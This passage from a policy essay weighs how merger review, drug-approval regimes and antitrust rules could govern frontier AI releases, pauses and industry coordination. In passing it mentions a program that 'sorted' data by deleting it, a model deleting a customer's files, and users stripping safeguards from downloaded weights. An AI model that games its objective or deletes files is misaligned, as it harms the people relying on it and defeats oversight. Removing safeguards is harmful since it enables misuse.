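Unlike merger law, the AI laws do not bar release during official review. A provider must notify the Commission if training its model takes more than 10²⁵ operations, but Articles 51 and 52 of the EU AI Act do not require it to hold back the model while the Commission assesses it. In California, a developer must publish a report about a new frontier model before or when it releases the model.

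Several proposals go further, usually with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as the model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, suggested an "FDA-like regulatory regime" to senators in 2023, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued that foundation models should be "safe before sale". Daniel Carpenter, a co-author of *Dark Speculation* who had already written a history of the FDA's drug reviews, examines the comparison in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The FDA makes a company run experiments on a drug and can veto the drug based on the results. Carpenter doubts that this combination of required experiments and a veto would work for frontier AI as it stands.

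The most basic difficulty Carpenter raises is defining the product. A drug is a particular molecule and a merger is a particular deal, but an AI model keeps changing. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, gives it web access in March and trains it further on programming in May. In June a customer adapts it for chemistry with a few days' computation. If only the January version needs approval, the chemistry version doesn't need review. If every version needs approval and 1,000 customers make their own, the regulator has more than 1,000 reviews to do. Carpenter points out that officials miss dangers either way, because a narrow definition lets models through unreviewed and a broad one gives inspectors too much to review. He also expects the problem to grow if models start to produce other models.

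Statistical evidence is also weaker for AI models because they keep changing. Drug reviewers can pool results from thousands of patients because they all take the same molecule, but results from one version of a model may not apply to the next. This adds to the problem of the incomplete list of harms.

Enforcement would also be harder for AI than for drugs. A company can hardly test a drug on people in secret, because it needs hospitals, patients and official registration, and insurers won't normally pay for an unapproved medicine. An AI developer can train a model without telling anyone. Carpenter thought that spending on chips and electricity might reveal large training runs. That was a reasonable hope in January 2024, but it looks weaker now that models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations are advancing the frontier. The LessWrong post by backslashN draws the same conclusion about international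 agreements that depend on watching large computing centres. Carpenter also notes that a failed drug is harmless on a shelf, whereas someone might steal a model that its developer decided not to release.

Even drug regulators struggle to get experiments finished once a product is on sale. Carpenter cites a study of new drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research.

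Speed is another obstacle. The FDA's standard review takes about ten months. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had released three stronger models by November, so a ten-month review begun in June would have ended in April 2027, long after the model was obsolete. A 30-day wait like the one for American mergers would have been workable, since those releases were roughly one to two months apart.

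It is harder to decide when the 30 days should begin. Merger law puts the wait before closing because the harm to customers starts after closing. With AI, harm can start inside the laboratory. The OpenAI models that got into Hugging Face did so during testing, and Anthropic has a model from November that scores 186.3 on its ability index, against 179.4 for the best model it sells. A wait before public release would not cover a model that a developer uses only internally. A better rule would start the 30 days when training ends and bar internal use, apart from safety tests, until they are over.

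Anthropic is trying a voluntary waiting period. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. Kaplan adds that both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. Those evaluators might do what agency staff do during a merger's waiting period, but they cannot go to court to extend the wait.

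Merger law's short waiting period can therefore be applied to frontier AI if officials change when it starts and must act before it ends. Full drug-style approval does not work yet. Carpenter would not rule it out permanently, because the FDA's powers grew in stages. The 1906 law let officials remove harmful drugs only after they were on sale. Congress began requiring proof of safety before sale in 1938 and proof that drugs work in 1962. For AI, Carpenter suggests starting with registration and learning from the information it provides. Cancer researchers often measure whether a tumour shrinks because waiting to see who survives takes too long, and he thinks the ease of getting past a model's safeguards might serve as a similar early sign.

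### Blocking, conditions and withdrawal

Merger officials have their best options before a deal closes, when they can try to block it or accept conditions, as the Commission did with Dow and DuPont. After a deal closes, they can seek a break-up, which worked with Giphy but so far has not with Instagram.

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of an AI model to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make its promises binding and close the matter. This is very close to how the Commission settles merger cases.

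Merger law's practice of attaching conditions can be applied to frontier AI, but the conditions need more supervision. Competition agencies generally prefer a company to sell a business, because a sale happens once and needs little supervision afterwards. Conditions on a model, such as stronger filters or checks on who may use it, are lasting promises about conduct, so somebody has to check that the provider keeps them, including when it releases the next version.

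Article 93 also lets the Commission demand that a provider reduce a risk only if the Commission's evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the clause about restricting or recalling a model requires only that the measure meet the general condition of being "necessary and appropriate". The EU's general principle of proportionality would probably lead a court to require more evidence for the stronger measure, but nobody has tested this.

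The EU's fines are large enough to matter, reaching 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could owe €600 million, whereas a company that hid an American merger for a year would owe about $19 million. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation and gives officials no power to withdraw a model.

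Withdrawing a model that runs on its developer's own computers is much easier than breaking up a company. The developer can stop answering requests within minutes and start again if the alarm proves false. A mistaken suspension would still harm customers who built products on the model, and that harm should be counted, but nobody would have to rebuild a business that was absorbed into another years ago. A temporary suspension should therefore need less evidence than a break-up.

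The Commission can block a merger more effectively than it can block a frontier AI model, though. Companies can rarely merge everywhere except Europe, so a European veto often ends the whole deal, as opposition in one jurisdiction helped to end Illumina's ownership of Grail. But an AI provider that withdraws its model from the European market can go on selling it elsewhere, and a pandemic started by a user in another country would still reach Europe.

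### Weights that anyone can copy

Withdrawal fails completely once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with suitable computers can then download them and run the model without the developer's help. The developer can't switch off those copies and has no list of who holds them.

A car maker can recall a faulty car because registration records show who owns it and the owner wants working brakes, but someone who plans to misuse a model wants to keep it. If 100,000 people download a model and 99.9 per cent delete it when asked, 100 copies remain, and each holder can make more. Some will have trained the model further, perhaps to remove its safeguards, and their versions may differ too much from the original for a search to find. Officials could still ask the main hosting sites to delete the file. That would stop casual users from getting it and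 so help prevent some accidents, but it would do little to stop a determined attacker.

Theft of a private model's weights creates the same problem, so how well withdrawal would work also depends on the developer's security.

The only reliable time to act on an open model is before its release, which makes the decision contentious. Masnick (2026) reports in Techdirt that the Trump administration considered restricting open-weight models in July 2026, and that Nvidia organised an open letter defending them. Most of the industry, but not Anthropic, signed the letter, believing that restrictions would do more harm than the models.

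While officials review a merger that has already closed, they can order the buyer to hold the two businesses separate so that a break-up remains possible. A developer could do something similar by offering a new model only through its own servers for a few months, then publishing the weights if no serious problems appeared. Officials would see how people try to misuse the model while the developer could still withdraw it. But once the weights were public, people could remove the safeguards used on the developer's servers, so testers would also have to try the model without them.

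## When protecting rivals conflicts with slowing development

If a developer keeps a new model on its own servers for a few months before publishing the weights, its rivals have that time to overtake it. Merger law exists to preserve this kind of competitive pressure, but some people who worry about catastrophic AI risk think the pressure is part of the danger.

### One more developer

Hemphill and Wu say the public loses when an incumbent removes a young rival, partly because improvement slows. Anyone who thinks AI is improving too fast to control would see that slowdown as a benefit.

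Felstead (2025) writes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that commercial pressure to build stronger systems could start a race to the bottom on safety. A developer that spends two extra months on testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, while most of the people the testing protects will never be its customers. A monopolist would have the same weak reason to protect people who aren't its customers, but it would lose much less by waiting. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the prospect of AI speeding up AI research. The statement says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

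The number of developers may affect the risk even apart from competitive pressure. If five developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 per cent. A single developer would be safer unless its own chance of causing one were higher than that. But if the developers train their models in much the same way and would all fail for the same reason, the chance is about 1 per cent however many there are.

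Concentration is also dangerous. A flaw in a monopolist's model would reach everyone who uses AI, officials would have no other developer to compare the monopolist with, and a government might struggle to control a company that far ahead. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that Europe's top antitrust enforcer sees competition as a protection against risk, but also raised the need to regulate AI companies.

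Rivals can also compete on safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market forces push the others to copy it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in adopting it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes this mechanism but objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. He adds that a company could set the example from second place.

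Competition on safety probably works best for harms that customers notice. A business will change supplier if a model deletes its files, but it has little reason to pay extra for a model that won't help a stranger make a pathogen. Recruits may care about that risk, so Amodei's example is a good one, though the evidence for it is his own account.

### A careful company buys a careless one

Suppose a leading developer wants to buy a smaller one whose models are nearly as good but whose safety testing is poor. A merger official thinks the smaller company has a 30 per cent chance of becoming a serious competitor, which would be worth $40 billion to customers, so the purchase has an expected cost of $12 billion. It would also bring $2 billion of benefits that no other buyer could offer. The expected net loss is $10 billion, so the official should block the purchase.

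If catastrophic harm is also counted, at the earlier figure of $100 trillion, a change of one in 10,000 in the chance of catastrophe is worth $10 billion, as much as the whole competition case.

| What the buyer does with the careless company | Change in the chance of catastrophe | Value of that change | Overall result, including competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies its own safeguards to the company's models | Down 5 in 10,000 | $50bn gain | $40bn gain |
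| Loses most of the staff, who start again elsewhere | None | $0 | $10bn loss |
| Uses the company's chips to speed up its own research | Up 2 in 10,000 | $20bn loss | $30bn loss |

An official who considered only competition would block all three purchases, while one who considered only the risk of catastrophe would allow the first, object to the third and have no view on the second. Nobody can measure a change in that risk of one in 10,000, so whoever guesses whether a purchase raises or lowers it in effect decides the case. If a merger agency accepted such arguments, every large developer would soon claim to be the careful one.

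Hemphill and Wu count only the benefits that this particular buyer could bring. If a safety regulator could order the careless company to test its models properly, better testing would not be a reason to let a competitor buy it. The European Commission has powers of this kind under the AI Act. The safety argument for such a purchase is stronger in the United States, where officials have few ways to make a careless developer improve. Even there, section 7 of the Clayton Act is about competition, so an official who blocked the third purchase to slow research would be going beyond it.

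### Six weeks of delay, two or three days of effect

A company can also slow down on its own. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the decision, and that six weeks is "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

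The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Anthropic's delay of one training run and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay's length (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

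Lifland expects more from the waiting period before a company uses a new model for its own AI research. Anthropic's 14-day version, if adopted throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for legislation would delay it by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Researchers lose little during the wait because they carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates fall short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide, but they come from the same model, so they don't independently confirm each other, and Lifland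 says the uncertainty is high.

A company that pauses alone can delay a dangerous ability only until a rival develops it. Suppose the leader would reach the ability in month 12 and its nearest rival in month 14. If the leader stops for six weeks, the ability arrives six weeks later. If it stops for six months, the rival gets there in month 14 anyway, so the public gains two months and the leader loses its lead. The rival might slow down as well, either because it relies on copying the leader or because the leader's example shames it. If it doesn't, the leader has no safety reason to wait beyond month 14 unless the others agree to wait too.

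Even an agreement among all the American companies would allow only a limited slowdown. Amodei estimates that their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so he wants a deal with China, which an antitrust waiver could not provide.

### What competitors may agree to

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may decide to slow development for its own reasons, even if it expects others to follow, but exchanging promises with rivals to do so may be illegal. Courts condemn price-fixing outright but judge many other agreements between competitors, including drug patent settlements that involve payments, under the rule of reason.

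The most difficult precedent for AI developers is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the rule of reason does not allow a defence that competition itself is harmful. Developers who say that racing makes AI unsafe would be making nearly the same argument. They would do better to argue that their cooperation helps competition work, for example by giving customers a common test for comparing models.

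Some invented agreements show how the risk grows.

| Agreement among developers | What customers might lose | Probable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Tell one another about dangerous incidents | Almost nothing | Lawful, if nobody shares prices or launch plans |
| Run the same safety test and publish the scores | Little, and they can compare models more easily | Lawful in most forms |
| Release no model that fails the test | Some products | Depends on whether the test is stricter than safety requires, and whether newcomers can pass it |
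| Train no larger model for six months | Better models from every participant at once | Serious risk of illegality, whatever the motive |

Felstead argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) that policymakers already have the tools to remove the fear of liability, and in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. The two positions are consistent because joint testing belongs near the top of the table and a pause at the bottom. Miller, a practising lawyer, also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

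### The request for a waiver

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. He wrote that the government need not join the companies' talks but should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly responded favourably the same day. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin the work.

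Altman's answer is right for much of what safety requires, because OpenAI can test its models, give evaluators access and publish incident reports without anyone's permission. But his answer does not address the problem of the leader and the rival two months behind, where the companies would have to make commitments to each other.

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation within days. On 15 September FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who said he was giving a personal opinion, told an audience at Georgetown University that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought they were asking for barriers to protect them from newcomers, according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree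 to an exemption, but other senators tried to attach one to military legislation, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

Ferguson's suspicion applies better to regulation than to a waiver. A costly testing rule that binds everyone burdens a newcomer more than a large company, but a slowdown that binds only the leaders gives newcomers time to catch up. Amodei had answered a similar charge in August, saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies, as Fortune (2026) reported. The proposal to apply the 10²⁵ threshold only to large developers is consistent with his claim.

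But leaders can profit from a joint slowdown without keeping anyone out. Suppose four companies each spend $20 billion a year on training, mainly to avoid falling behind the other three. If they all agreed to spend $10 billion, they would keep the same positions and together save $40 billion a year, while customers got worse models. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether companies asking for a joint slowdown want safety or higher profits. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of its motives, because slowing down alone puts a company at a disadvantage.

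The scope of the request is also in dispute. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Protecting conversations about incidents is much narrower than protecting what is in the last row of the table, and some of the confusion may come from people using one word for both.

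In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) reject an antitrust exemption, calling the request for one "a ruse," but propose a structure for safety discussions in the meantime. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and concludes that the industry can't be trusted to restrain itself. He argues that outside monitoring works in banking because the government can punish a bank. On this view, AI companies need a regulator more than permission to talk to each other.

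### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, mostly through the essay and the public replies of 12 September, and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. They also point to the employees' statement in July as an early sign of coordination.

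Huamani reports that the subscribers accept a company's right to slow down alone and to ask Congress or the White House for regulation or an exemption. They object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. The plaintiffs are therefore arguing for competition on safety grounds as well as consumer grounds.

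The plaintiffs' main difficulty will be proving an agreement. Executives who praise one another's essays have not necessarily promised anything, and Altman's reply looks more like a plan to act independently. Anthropic's delay in November was also the sort of restraint the plaintiffs say is lawful. But companies can reach an understanding through a public exchange, and the claim would be more plausible if they all slowed down soon afterwards.

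If the subscribers did prove an agreement, the court would count their losses, but the ruling in the engineers' case would leave it little room to consider any reduction in the risk of catastrophe. If slower progress made a subscription worth $2 a month less to each of 50 million subscribers for a year, they would lose $1.2 billion in total. A slowdown that reduced the probability of a $100 trillion catastrophe by 1.2 in 100,000 would avoid an equal expected loss.

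### Guidance instead of an exemption

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust experts' views on how the law should treat an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption and welcomed guidance from the agencies. The answers are anonymous, and the Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel and gives no count, so the answers are more useful for learning the arguments than for judging the balance of expert opinion.

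One respondent pointed out that industries have often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought a standard-setting body could handle safety under existing law, and a third preferred regulation in advance because the developers had shown they would not remove the risks on their own. The sharpest answer was that agencies should not weigh safety against lost competition at all, because the engineers' case arguably forbids it, the agencies lack the expertise, and people would soon seek the same treatment for other social goals. At least one respondent was willing to consider an exemption for explicit coordination.

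The Justice Department can already give guidance through a business review letter, which tells a company whether the department intends to challenge a plan. The two agencies are also updating their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Such guidance is easy to issue and revise, which is a good reason to prefer it to a statute in a fast-moving industry. But it covers only what the agencies will do, and subscribers brought the September case. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and a favorable letter from the Justice Department would not stop them. Under a 1984 law that Congress later widened, companies that notify the agencies of a joint research venture face only single damages. Joint safety testing might qualify for that protection, but a promise to stop training would be a poor fit.

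Officials can also examine the danger directly. Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the FTC has opened an investigation of leading AI laboratories and METR over the potential dangers of their technology. If the government can set and enforce a safety rule, companies have less need to agree on one, and competitors do not conspire merely by obeying the same law.

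### Crane and the end of mandated competition

Both sides of the waiver dispute assume that competition will remain the normal way to organise the industry. Daniel Crane, a law professor at the University of Michigan, doubts that it will. In *Antitrust After the Coming Wave* (2024), he argues that AI, robotics and other new technologies will undermine four assumptions behind antitrust law.

Competitive prices are supposed to reveal what people want and which producers are efficient, but AI systems may learn both more directly and may even shape what people want. Competition is also supposed to give managers good incentives, because nobody can see their motives. Crane thinks the reverse is true of AI, because people can see its programmed objectives but not the steps it takes. He expects costs and network effects to favour a few enormous firms, and those firms' methods of colluding and excluding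 rivals to develop faster than enforcers can respond.

Crane considers three responses. Governments could keep insisting on competition between firms, which he thinks they will do for now. They could accept the giants and try to create rivalry inside them, which he expects to fail for similar reasons. Or they could regulate the giants as natural monopolies, like water or electricity companies. Regulators usually set such companies' prices from costs and revenues, but Crane would have them regulate an AI's objective function, the goal it is programmed to pursue. For example, they could direct it to maximise social welfare and share the gains among the firm's stakeholders.

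The plan's weakest point is that it depends on the objective being readable. Developers train a frontier model with examples and rewards rather than writing its goals in code, and what it ends up pursuing may differ from what they intended. Even a clear objective can go wrong, as with the program that learned to "sort" data by deleting it. A regulator who ordered a dominant firm's AI to maximise social welfare would first need a solution to the alignment problem, and would have no second firm to fall back on if that solution failed.

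Crane's point about demand also makes the plan harder to supervise. If an AI can shape what people want, customer satisfaction is no longer evidence that it serves them well, so the regulator needs another measure of welfare. People disagree about what that measure should be, which is one reason to leave many choices to markets.

The prediction that a few giants will dominate is also uncertain. OpenAI and Anthropic both grew alongside much larger companies, and better algorithms have reduced the computation that a strong model needs. The licence-and-hire deals support Crane's prediction. But if officials treated concentration as inevitable, they would have less reason to challenge such deals, which could help bring about the outcome he predicts. Crane does not ask officials to treat it as inevitable. He calls his forecasts speculative, puts the change years or decades away and recommends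 no immediate steps.

His regulated monopoly might still appeal to someone who wants to slow AI down, because a single supervised developer would have no domestic rival to race. But it would still have foreign rivals, and a regulator who told it to wait six months would face the argument that Chinese laboratories were about six months behind.
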